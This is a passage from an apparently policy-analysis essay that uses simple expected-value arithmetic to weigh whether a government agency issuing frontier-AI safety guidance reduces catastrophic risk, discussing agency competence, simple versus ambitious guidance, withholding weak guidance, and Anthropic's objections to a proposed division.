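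*p* = the chance that anyone could write good guidance now × the chance that the agency writes it, if somebody could

Money and careful design mostly affect the second part. Suppose the first part is 50%. A poor agency with a 40% chance of finding the right advice gives a *p* of 20%, and a good one with an 80% chance gives 40%. The improvement lowers expected risk by another 2.2%. In the example with a million deaths, that is worth $2.2 billion over ten years, which would justify spending up to $220 million more a year on the agency, compared with the US centre's whole budget of $10 million.

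If the first part is only 15%, even a perfect agency cannot get *p* above 15%. Its guidance would still lower risk slightly, but not by enough to be worth $1.1 billion. Recruitment therefore addresses Anthropic's objection that officials would be incompetent, but does little to address its other objection, that the science is missing. Research can raise the first part over time, and an agency can fund some of it, but that is a reason to fund research before issuing much guidance.

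Designers can also choose easier subjects, such as protecting model files, though advice on these may prevent fewer catastrophes. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends starting with simple limits, such as a temporary pause or minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Officials would then work towards judging each company's risk directly, which would be better if they did it well.

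Suppose simple guidance has a 60% chance of cutting risk by 5%, ambitious guidance has a 20% chance of cutting it by 20%, and either kind raises risk by 1% if it fails. The ambitious version is better, with an expected reduction of 3.2% against 2.6%. But the AI Futures Project warns that a badly run system of risk assessments could crowd out approaches that are harder to game. If failed ambitious guidance raises risk by 3% for this reason, its expected reduction drops to 1.6%, and the simple version is better.

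The agency can improve its chances further by withholding guidance when its evidence is poor. In the lock-in example, guidance raised expected risk by 1.2%. If the agency recognised and withheld half of its useless guidance, expected risk would fall by 0.9% instead. A law that requires guidance on every subject by a fixed date removes this option.

None of these choices helps if the people who make them have other goals, or if their successors can undo them. The US centre has changed its name and leadership, which suggests that a legislator who votes for a strong agency may get a weak one a few years later. Legislators should therefore base their votes on the *p* they expect from the bill as written, including the chance that later governments neglect the agency. For example, a supporter of the unfunded office in the July FRONTIER Act should not judge it as though Congress had already funded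 it generously.

The defenders' reply is stronger while a bill can still be amended. In July 2024, Anthropic could have asked the Legislature to give the division higher salaries, a narrower mandate and permission to publish nothing until the evidence was good enough, instead of asking the Legislature to eliminate it.
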